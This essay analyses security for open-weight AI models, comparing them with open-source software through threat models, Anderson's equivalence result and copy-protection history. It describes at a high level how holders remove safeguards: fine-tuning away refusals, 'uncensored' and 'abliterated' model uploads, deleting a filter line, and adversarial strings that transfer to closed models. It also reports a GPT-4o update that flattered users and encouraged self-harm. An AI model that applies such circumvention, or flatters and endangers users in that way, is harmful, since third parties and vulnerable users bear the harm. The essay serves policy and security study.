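# Who counts as the defender when the misuser holds the model's weights

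## The parties involved in open-source software and open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights on computers they control and let people use the model only through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs).

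Companies and experts now publicly disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised MIT Technology Review's October 2026 coverage of the two sides. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Some experts see safety advantages in openness and compare open models to open-source software, whose public code outsiders help to secure.

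How far the comparison with open-source software holds depends on who is defending what, and against whom. This is easy to answer for a web server, but for an open-weight model the answer depends on whose copy of the model we mean.

### Threat models, and a web server as the case

Security engineers record such assumptions in a threat model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who draft internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to be able to use against a resource, including information, computing power, and control of the system. A threat model also rules some dangers out of scope, since an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly any system. The guide's own model of the internet assumes that the attacker has almost complete control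 of the network between two computers, but that neither computer has been compromised. Rescorla and Korver write that protection becomes "extraordinarily difficult" once an attacker has compromised one of them.

That definition focuses on the attacker, but the *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of some entity, such as a host or a piece of data. A usable threat model therefore names what needs protecting, for whom, against whom, and what the adversary can do.

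Apache HTTP Server is an open-source program that answers requests for web pages. Its maintainers publish the source code, and a company that uses the program runs a copy on its own machine. An outsider can send that machine any request but cannot log in to it or change its software, so the outsider must exploit a flaw to do harm.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache HTTP Server 2.4 vulnerabilities* page lists CVE-2026-119618, a critical flaw in the server's handling of HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol. The flaw could corrupt memory and let an attacker run code on the server, and it affected every release from 2.4.55 through 2.4.70. The security team received a report of it on 26 October 2026 from a scanning tool that Anthropic operates, and another on 3 November from two Google researchers, Anthony Weems and Simon Scannell. The maintainers fixed the flaw and released version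 2.4.71 on 11 November. This is the foundation's usual process. The finder reports the flaw privately, the project's security team works on it privately with the finder, and the project releases a new version, then announces the flaw and explains how to apply the fix.

The last step is for the company to install 2.4.71. Its server stays exposed until then, an interval known as the patch gap. The maintainers write the repair and the company decides whether to install it, while the attacker has no say. The company has every reason to install it, because it owns the copy under attack and would suffer along with its customers if the attack worked.

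### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University considers a model "open" if its weights are available, and treats everything else as a matter of degree. Some developers also publish the training data, the surrounding code, or an account of how they built and tested the model, but many publish little beyond the weights.

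Because developers withhold so much when they release a model's weights, several writers object to calling these models open source. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares Meta's Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Definition, the software industry's standard for the label. The licence failed the standard because it excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses. Meta could fix those failures by rewriting the licence, without changing the model. But the definition also requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and some changes to a model require the training data, which Meta did not release.

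An open-weight model is harder to inspect than open-source software if its training set isn't released. Someone who finds a security bug in open-source code can often get a long way towards working out why it occurs, while someone who notices an oddity in a model mostly has to guess at the cause. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training set, though an outsider cannot check this without the set.

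It is also harder for outsiders to contribute to an open-weight model than to an open-source project. In an open-source project, an outsider can propose a change, called a pull request, and every user benefits if the maintainers accept it. Intel and AMD regularly do this so that Linux, the open-source operating system, works well on their chips. Nobel and colleagues see no equivalent for weights, because nobody can confidently offer an improvement without predicting how it will change the model's behaviour, and to predict that, contributors would want to experiment with the training data.

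Open-source developers can also fork a project, taking its code and developing it separately. Apple did this when it built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from existing open-source work. Forking a model in this full sense would require the training data and the freedom to change the architecture. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

The weights do allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Nobel and colleagues imagine an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes like him. They also mention BadLlama, a version of Llama without the original's safeguards. They call such changes tinkering, which seems fair compared with what it takes to compete with Meta. But tinkering may be all that is needed by someone who wants an existing model without its refusals. Casper, O'Brien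 and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

A licence can forbid certain uses, but a developer may struggle to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

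### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights. Refusal training, for instance, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, in the hope that the model never learns it.

Other safeguards run outside the model, on the systems people use to reach it. Classifiers check users' inputs and the model's outputs. The provider can also monitor for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to the same coverage in *Media Monitor*.

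In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained what happens to a developer's safeguards when it releases a model's weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so the developer can no longer apply them to everyone. Refusal training stays in the weights and reaches every user, but a holder, meaning anyone with a copy on hardware they control, can often reverse it easily. (It is harder to say how well other trained-in safeguards withstand a hostile holder.) The developer also can no longer withdraw the model or improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation as weaknesses come to light.

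Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from a single website, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

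The developer loses these measures after release, but whoever runs an open-weight model can still put classifiers around it and monitor how people use it. A developer can make that easier by publishing filters along with the weights. Casper and colleagues think such filters can be very valuable, but also that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Whoever holds the weights therefore decides whether any of these safeguards stay in place.

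### Five parties and one bank

The same few parties turn up in nearly every argument about open weights.

| Party | What it does | Does it have the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides whether to publish it | Yes, the original |
| Hosting platform | Stores published models and lets people download them | Yes, on others' behalf |
| Deployer | Runs the model for a legitimate purpose and wants it to behave as specified | Yes |
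| Misuser | Uses a model to harm others | Yes, in the case at issue |
| Target | Suffers the harm | Perhaps not |

The best-known hosting platform is Hugging Face. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there. By autumn 2026 the site held over three million public models of all kinds, according to a Hugging Face figure on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page. A platform can take a model down, but Casper and colleagues point out that at this scale it has trouble finding the models that break its rules. A takedown also doesn't remove copies that people already have. A model may be modified and redistributed several times, often across borders, before it reaches a deployer, who may then be running a version that the original developer never saw.

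Deployers and misusers both hold the model's weights, and publication gives them the same access. The benefits of open weights that AISI lists include that a user can run the model privately and that no provider can change or discontinue it. Businesses value these benefits, which would also be useful to criminals.

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model as the chatbot on its website. Such use is ordinary. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues named Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash among the companies using Llama for work such as customer service and document review. A fraudster opens the chat window and tries to trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's details. The fraudster may have downloaded the same model and practised the attack on it, much as an attacker can study Apache's source code. But the copy under attack runs on the bank's machine, and the fraudster can reach it only through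 the chat window.

Here, as with the web server, the bank owns the copy, and the bank and its customers stand to lose. The bank can respond by tightening its filters, blocking the user, cutting the chatbot off from account records or switching to a different model. Every safeguard that depends on controlling access works, because the bank controls access to its own chatbot. The repair may be messier, though, than installing a new release of Apache. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft, warn that flaws in AI systems tend to be harder to diagnose than flaws in other computer systems, and that some are inherent to the model or its training data.

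Suppose a criminal downloads the same model onto a private machine. The criminal fine-tunes away its refusals, or finds a copy from which someone else has already removed them, and uses it to draft persuasive emails to the bank's staff and search the bank's network for a way in. This time the criminal owns the copy, but the harm falls on the bank and its customers, who may never have downloaded any model. Even if the developer publishes a version with firmer refusals the next morning, the bank gains no protection by installing it, because the criminal can keep using the old copy.

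The bank can still teach its staff to distrust unexpected emails, and it can watch its network for intruders. If the criminal's model has been probing for CVE-2026-119618, the bank can install Apache 2.4.71, which protects the server just as in the open-source software case. But these measures only protect what belongs to the bank and have no effect on the criminal's model.

Defending a model is therefore a different task from defending people against it, though researchers use "attack" and "defence" for both. To the bank's security team, defending the chatbot means keeping the fraudster from misdirecting it, in order to protect the bank. When Casper and colleagues discuss techniques for defending open-weight models, they largely mean making a model resist its own holder, in order to protect third parties.

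NIST separates the protection of an organisation's own AI systems from resilience against attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues call the first area "Secure", with customer service among their examples, and the second "Thwart". A NIST slide labels them "Securing AI in the enterprise" and "Protecting the enterprise from AI". The bank's chatbot belongs under "Secure" and the criminal's copy under "Thwart". A third area, "Defend", covers organisations that use AI to protect themselves, as the bank would if it ran a model to look for holes in its network before the criminal found them.

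The scheme is for organisations that maintain computer systems, but some targets of misuse have no system they could patch to protect themselves. Children depicted in synthetic child sexual abuse material are one example. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

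## The argument from open-source software that openness helps defenders

Anthropic's scanning tool and the two Google researchers reported the same Apache flaw eight days apart. Apache's source code is public, so anyone else could have looked for the flaw. Supporters of open-source software have argued since the 1990s that this kind of scrutiny makes public code safer, and companies that publish model weights now make the same argument about AI.

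### Many eyes, including the attacker's

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how volunteers built Linux. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond reasoned that every user puts slightly different demands on a program and brings different skills to a problem, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. The people hunting bugs must report to a coordinating developer but hardly need to talk to each other, so a project can add many of them without much extra coordination.

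Raymond's first wording was that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that one person usually finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is harder. Raymond accepted the correction. The distinction will matter for AI models, where outsiders are better placed to find a problem than to understand it.

The old objection to openness is that attackers can read the code too. Anderson, whose work comes next, quotes this objection from Kenneth Brown's white paper *Opening the Open Source Debate* (2002), which warned that potential hackers could study public software closely for weaknesses.

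AI has revived the objection that public code helps attackers. In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet wrote that human hackers lack the time and patience to find every flaw, while an AI model can scan a whole codebase systematically. He compared publishing the code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Digital Health News reported in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) that NHS England, which oversees England's health service, had told staff to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary.

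Guidance the UK government issued the same month, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, recommends the opposite. It says that source code speeds up an attacker's analysis and that AI may increase this effect, but that the advantage is usually small compared with the weaknesses themselves and the time a team takes to fix them. Attackers can probe a running service without seeing its code, and making a repository private does little good if someone has already copied it.

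So both camps accept that openness helps attackers as well as defenders, and they disagree about who gains more.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, analysed the question mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and its 2005 revision, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He applied a model that engineers use to predict how software becomes more reliable with testing. Under the model's standard assumptions, opening a system helps attack and defence equally.

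The proof starts with a single bug. Suppose that each random test of a program has a small chance $E_i$ of triggering bug number $i$. The probability that the bug is still undetected after $t$ tests is

$$p_i(t) = e^{-E_i t}$$

If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the bug, the bug has about a 37 per cent chance of remaining undetected after 1,000 tests and almost no chance after 10,000.

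A large program contains many bugs, some easy to trigger and some extremely hard. To get the chance that the next test fails, take each bug's chance of still being there, multiply it by the chance that a test triggers it, and add up the results:

$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

Here $K$ is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code, and better code has a lower $K$. (Anderson's two papers print the sum without the factor $E_i$ in front. The derivation he relies on, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, includes it.)

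Each bug's chance of survival falls exponentially with testing, but the failure rate of the whole program falls much more slowly, as $K/t$, because testing removes the easy bugs first and leaves the hard ones. After 10,000 tests, a bug that shows up once in a hundred tests has almost certainly gone, and one that shows up once in a billion still causes few failures. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in 10,000 tests. Doubling the testing therefore only halves the failure rate. Measurements on IBM mainframe operating systems had already shown this pattern in the 1980s, and engineers had a similar rule of thumb that software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

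If the owner closes the source, people can only feed the program inputs and watch what happens. Bugs then become harder to find by some factor λ, which Anderson, citing earlier work, puts between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The same factor applies to testers and attackers, because an attacker looking for a way in is in effect testing the program too.

Take λ = 5 and 10,000 tests. If the code is open, the chance that an attacker's next attempt hits a bug is $K/10{,}000$. If it is closed, the 10,000 tests do only as much work as 2,000 open ones, and more bugs remain. An attacker who had stolen the source would succeed at a rate of $K/2{,}000$. But an ordinary attacker lacks the source too and works five times more slowly, which brings the rate back down to $K/10{,}000$. In general,

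$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

and λ cancels.

| Who can read the source | Open tests' worth of work done | Attacker's slowdown | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | None | K/10,000 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 5 times | K/10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 5 times | K/50,000 |

A company that keeps its code private hopes for the last row, where attackers do five times worse because only the company's staff can read the source. Anderson replies that staff do only a small part of the testing. A big commercial product might have dozens of in-house testers and tens of thousands of outsiders trying it without the source. Even if λ were 100, fifty insiders would only match 5,000 outsiders, and outsiders would soon account for most of the effective testing. The product ends up close to the middle row.

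AI may have weakened that reply. A company can now use a model to check its private code far more thoroughly than its staff could, while outsiders still work without the source. If inside testing comes to dominate, the company gets close to the last row. This would be a better argument for Cal.com's decision than Pumfleet's, because defenders can scan open code just as attackers can.

Openness can help defenders by letting them share the cost of finding flaws. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), a blog post, starts from AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Each attempt cost about $12,500 for a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process and customers pay for. The models AISI tested kept making progress as the budget grew. If that holds generally, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than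 attackers do, and companies that depend on the same open-source library can together spend more than any one of those companies could alone. The post concedes that a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it too.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's theorem implies that openness favours neither defenders nor attackers. Anyone who claims that it favours one side has to show that a real system departs from the theorem's assumptions in a way that gives that side an advantage. Anderson made the same point in a talk to a London Linux group, according to The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*.

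The theorem holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work. It also assumes that the bugs are independent and that people find them at random and fix each one immediately. Anderson describes many ways these assumptions fail.

Immediate fixing is the least realistic of these assumptions. IBM, for example, repaired mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers are also slow to install updates, often for good reason, because an update can break a critical system. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks used flaws for which a patch was already available. Eric Rescorla concluded from this that if a program has a huge stock of unrelated flaws, fixing one makes patched copies barely safer, while announcing it makes unpatched copies trivial to attack.

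Delays can weaken the case for either open or closed software. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, attackers may easily check whether it works on Linux by browsing the source, while checking Windows may take much more work. That gives people attacking the open system a head start. But vendors of closed products have often failed to act on bug reports until bad publicity forced them to. Anderson once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all that time arguing over which department was to blame.

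Bugs are not always independent. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry examined the specialised processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, and this obscurity let related flaws accumulate. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. But defenders can also benefit when flaws are related. Once programmers knew that many break-ins used the same memory error, the stack overflow, they could build tools that blocked that whole class of attack.

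Testing is rarely random. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and an enemy government might study the dull code that runs smartcard readers on Linux much more closely than any volunteer would. Anderson compares this to the Wild West, where bandits could gather to rob a single bank while the sheriff's men had to guard every bank.

Some departures favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their code, which would lower $K$. Users of Linux or Apache may be more willing to report problems than Windows users who simply reboot, which would make each hour of testing more productive. As a rough check, Anderson notes that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should therefore have had far more testing. He surmises that Linux's better code and better testing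 made up the difference. This is weak evidence, because it compares two very different products. Anderson wanted studies of a program that had split into an open version and a closed one, which would be a much fairer test.

Even if openness helps attackers and defenders equally, the two sides may not be evenly matched. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who has searched for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having already found that bug. The attacker has this advantage whether the code is open or closed.

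### From source code to weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, carried the open-source argument over to AI in a letter of July 2024 that accompanied a release of Llama. He could have argued that the benefits of open models outweigh some extra risk. As Nobel and colleagues point out, he went much further and claimed that open models are safer than closed ones, because more people can scrutinise them, just as with open-source software. (He also argued that large institutions could use AI to check bad actors, which is a separate claim.)

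The software industry has since taken up the argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, says open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. It predicts that many teams will find and fix flaws in open models. The letter also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

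By Anderson's reasoning, scrutiny alone is not enough to make open models safer, because attackers can scrutinise them too. In the earlier example of a bank that runs an open-weight model as its chatbot, a bug is any message that gets the chatbot to reveal a customer's details. A fraudster with the same weights can search for such messages at home, and so can the bank's staff and any researcher. If the theorem's assumptions held, this extra searching would not change how safe the bank is. Openness would make the bank safer only if it changed something else, for example by bringing in researchers who search better than fraudsters do, or by letting the bank respond faster.

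There is reason to think openness improves the search for vulnerabilities. The developer of a closed model decides who may test it, and often keeps the findings private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that releasing the weights lets more people look for vulnerabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that testers with the weights can use the same tools as a real attacker, so they can imitate an attack more realistically than someone who can only send messages to a closed service. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that openness lowers the cost of independent security research, which produces filters, monitoring tools and other products that everyone can share.

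Testers of a closed service also struggle to know what they are testing. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note that the service may add hidden instructions, filters and web search to the model, and that outsiders can't separate the effects of these additions from the model's own. If the service declines a dangerous request, for instance, the refusal might come from the model's training or from a filter. A researcher who has the weights can run the model alone and find out.

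Open models, like open-source software, also make users less dependent on a vendor. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, explains why Mozilla, where he is chief technology officer, signed the open letter. He advises developers who mainly use a closed model to keep an open one ready to run, so that they can switch cheaply if they need to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the related point that open-weight models reduce single points of failure. Anderson's nine months of wasted notice show why this is useful for security. A bank with its own copy of a model can block a dangerous kind of message the day it learns of it, even if the developer is still deciding who is responsible for the problem.

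The case is clearest for research that needs the weights. A closed model can show that some behaviour is possible, but it is much less useful for measuring how a model behaves, since the company may change or retire it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can rerun an experiment on the same model years later.

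Some research requires the weights, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Open weights are only sometimes enough for this work, according to Michaelov and colleagues, because some questions also require the training data or code. Such research may do little for the copies already in use, but it could help developers build later models with fewer flaws, which would lower $K$ for those models.

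The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to understanding a problem, which Torvalds distinguishes from finding one. Having the weights makes a bad behaviour easier to find, but tracing it to its cause is harder. Nobel and colleagues expect that deployers who find a deep flaw may have to go back to the developer for a solution, much as they would with a closed product. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made a stronger claim, that people can't scrutinise AI models as they can other software, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world*. His claim is too strong if it means that outside testing is useless, but it is a fair reason not to expect volunteers to repair a model as they repair Linux.

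A fix still has to reach the copy under attack. For an open-weight model, it works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. The bank would adopt a fix for its chatbot, though perhaps late, like software customers who put off an update because they worry about breaking their systems but still want to be safe from attack. Anderson allows for slow customers and evasive vendors in describing how patching works, but still assumes that whoever controls the copy wants the fix. A criminal who downloaded a model to help with fraud would refuse it.

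## The argument that the owner of the copy is the adversary

A bank wants its chatbot to refuse a fraudster's requests, but a criminal with a private copy of the same model wants it to comply. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), which compares open-source software with language models whose developers publish everything about them, counts this conflict among the differences between the two that matter most for security. Someone who runs flawed software usually suffers from the flaw, but the victims of a model stripped of its restrictions are people who never use it.

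The argument has four premises:

1. The harm falls on someone other than the holder.
2. The holder regards the safeguard as the defect and its removal as the repair.
3. The holder controls the copy, so nobody else can change it.
4. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

If all four are true, nobody who wants to repair the misuser's copy can do so, no matter how good the repair is or how many volunteers worked on it.

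Open weights cause trouble when the holder of a copy wants its safeguards removed and nobody else can change that copy. The Apache maintainers can't recall an old version of their software or force a company to install a new one either, but they don't need to, because the company wants the fix. A fraudster may also want to misuse a closed model, but the developer controls the copy and can tighten its safeguards overnight.

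Ordinary software security has partly similar cases, in which the owner of a computer has too little incentive to protect others. Anderson and Moore observe in *Information Security Economics* that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it doesn't bear the full cost of failure. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who looked at the market for anti-virus software in 2000, when a typical virus used the computers it infected to attack the website of a company such as Amazon. A consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking her own hard disk, but she would be less willing to pay to protect a rich corporation. Unlike a misuser, though, she has no objection to a free automatic update.

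Even holders who mean no harm may refuse a safety fix. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that software updates usually make a program work better or protect its user, while safety updates to a model often remove a capability. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator would rather keep the version that allows it, and may prefer not to report its flaws. Holders who would accept a fix may never hear of it, because models have nothing like the app stores and automatic updaters that deliver software patches, and many run offline.

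### A copy that never improves

Anderson's equivalence result assumes that somebody fixes each bug as soon as anybody finds it. It also implicitly assumes that testers and attackers work on the same system, so that every fix makes the attacker's job harder. With open weights, the testers may be improving one copy while the misuser works on another.

An example with invented numbers, which is not Anderson's, shows how much this matters. Let a bug be any message that gets a model to help with a fraud it should refuse, and let the constant $K$, which reflects the quality of the original, be 1. The developer runs 1,000 tests, fixes what they turn up and publishes the weights. A random attempt then gets past the safeguard with probability

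$$\frac{K}{t} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Outsiders run another 9,000 tests, and the developer publishes a new version with the fixes. An attempt on an updated copy succeeds once in 10,000 tries. A bank that installs the update makes its chatbot ten times harder to trick, which is the benefit claimed in the open-source argument.

The misuser keeps the old version, where the rate is still one in 1,000 and no testing after release can lower it. That rate also gives very little protection on a private machine. The bank can block a customer who sends hundreds of suspicious messages, but nobody is watching the misuser, who can leave a program trying messages all night and then reuse the first one that works. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent.

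The extra testing can even help the misuser. In this example, the number of flaws that the 9,000 tests should turn up is

$$\int_{1{,}000}^{10{,}000} \frac{1}{t}\,dt = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$$

or two or three. If the testers publish them so that others can protect themselves, the misuser can read the list and succeed on the first try. Rescorla worried that announcing a fix makes unpatched copies trivial to attack, but he had in mind customers who would get round to patching eventually. The misuser never will.

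The misuser can also skip the search and delete the check. Seger and colleagues report that anyone could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code.

| Copy and method | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Bank's updated copy, random message | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misuser's old copy, random message | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misuser's old copy, published flaw | Close to certain |
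| Misuser's old copy, check deleted | No safeguard left to get past |

Testing before release therefore protects people from every copy, at least until someone deletes the safeguard, while testing after release protects them only from copies whose holders update. Outsiders' work could still affect the misuser indirectly if the developer uses it to build a better-defended successor and the misuser wants the successor's greater skills. Messages that get past the safeguard would then be harder to find, but a misuser who can delete the safeguard would get the new skills anyway.

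For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI ran a similar test before it published gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, which tested what it could do without its safeguards, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

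### How a community improves the misuser's copy

People who regard refusals as bugs can hunt them in parallel, as Raymond's Linux volunteers did with ordinary bugs. The results include thousands of models on Hugging Face labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning stripped of their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds made from gpt-oss alone. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have also found versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

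The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. But a misuser doesn't need the skill if someone else has already uploaded a copy without them. The uploader might be a novelist tired of refusals, or a hobbyist who objects to them on principle, rather than a criminal.

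Anderson and Moore describe three ways the result of a group effort can depend on its members. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood defences, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. He compared it with a city under missile attack, whose safety depends on the single best defensive shot. Varian added the case in which everyone's efforts add up, and Anderson and Moore suggest that testing software for vulnerabilities may be like that. Removing the refusals from a public model is more like the missile case, except that the result depends on the best attacker rather than the best defender, so a safeguard has to withstand the ablest person willing to attack it and share the result.

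A community can also use open models to practise attacks on closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. This partly supports the open-source argument, because the developers of closed models can study the attack and change their models in response, but people who already have a copy of Vicuna can ignore the discovery or use the attack themselves.

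### Earlier systems that treated the owner as the enemy

Most computer security aims to protect the owner of a machine. In *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) called threat models that treat the owner as a threat "the exception rather than the rule" in the field's history. The exceptions give some idea of how well a safeguard might work against an owner who wants to remove it.

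Pay television is one example. A broadcaster scrambles its signal and supplies a decoder that sits in the customer's living room. If the restriction annoys many people, many will try to break it. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV enciphered the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany could no longer watch it legally. Anderson reports that they put considerable energy into breaking the system. He uses the episode to illustrate how much better hostile testers can be than evaluators paid by the vendor.

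A broadcaster has one advantage over the developer of an open-weight model. Its customers keep needing the signal, while someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) mentions that pay-television companies changed their session keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless and a pirate needed a constant supply of new ones.

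Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft were mainly interested in copy protection for music, films and software. They assumed that some users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link users to one another. If so, copy protection has to stop everyone, because one expert who defeats it can supply everybody else.

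Biddle and colleagues called the worst kind of failure "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one player also works on the others. The encryption on DVDs failed this way. The code for defeating it spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although a US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. They also observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

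Open weights are harder to protect than DVDs in two respects. First, the maker of a protected player can try to build each one differently, so that breaking one doesn't help break another, but everyone who downloads a model gets an identical copy, so a change that removes the refusals from one copy will work on all of them. Second, an expert has to extract a film before others can copy it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives everyone a copyable version from the start.

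Still, copy protection partly worked. Biddle and colleagues estimated that protection systems typically held for months to years, though mostly on material that few people were eager to copy. DVDs sold extremely well despite the broken encryption, because a film studio succeeds if most of its customers pay. Whether partial success would be enough for an AI safeguard depends on the harm. A safeguard that stops nine people in ten would prevent much casual harassment or petty fraud, but it would be much less reassuring if one determined person could use the model to help make a biological weapon.

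Some companies responded to the weakness of software protection by trying to change the hardware. In the early 2000s, an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM promoted a design called trusted computing. A chip in each PC would record which hardware and software the machine was running, and would release the keys to protected files only if that combination was approved. A film company could then check over the internet that a customer's player was unaltered before sending the film.

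In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) responded to the claim that trusted computing would make PCs more secure by asking "security for whom?" He wrote that the design would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. He also reported a more charitable view from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham thought it was right to constrain the users of some machines. For instance, people shouldn't be able to turn back a car's odometer before selling it.

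The odometer is a better comparison for AI misuse than the DVD, because a tamper-proof odometer protects a third party, the next buyer, from being cheated by the owner, while copy protection protects the seller's income. So a safeguard that works against the person who holds the device isn't wrong in principle. But it is hard to build and could be used for other purposes. Anderson expected trusted computing to become steadily harder to break, though never impossible for a well-funded opponent. He also feared that companies would use it to lock out competitors and that governments would use it for censorship.

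Schoen proposed a compromise that would let the owner of a PC always overrule the companies whose software was on it. The design would still have protected against viruses and intruders, but it could not have enforced anything against the owner, which was the point of the proposal. This compromise would not work for AI safeguards meant to bind a misuser, because a holder who can overrule a restriction can do so for any reason, including a bad one.

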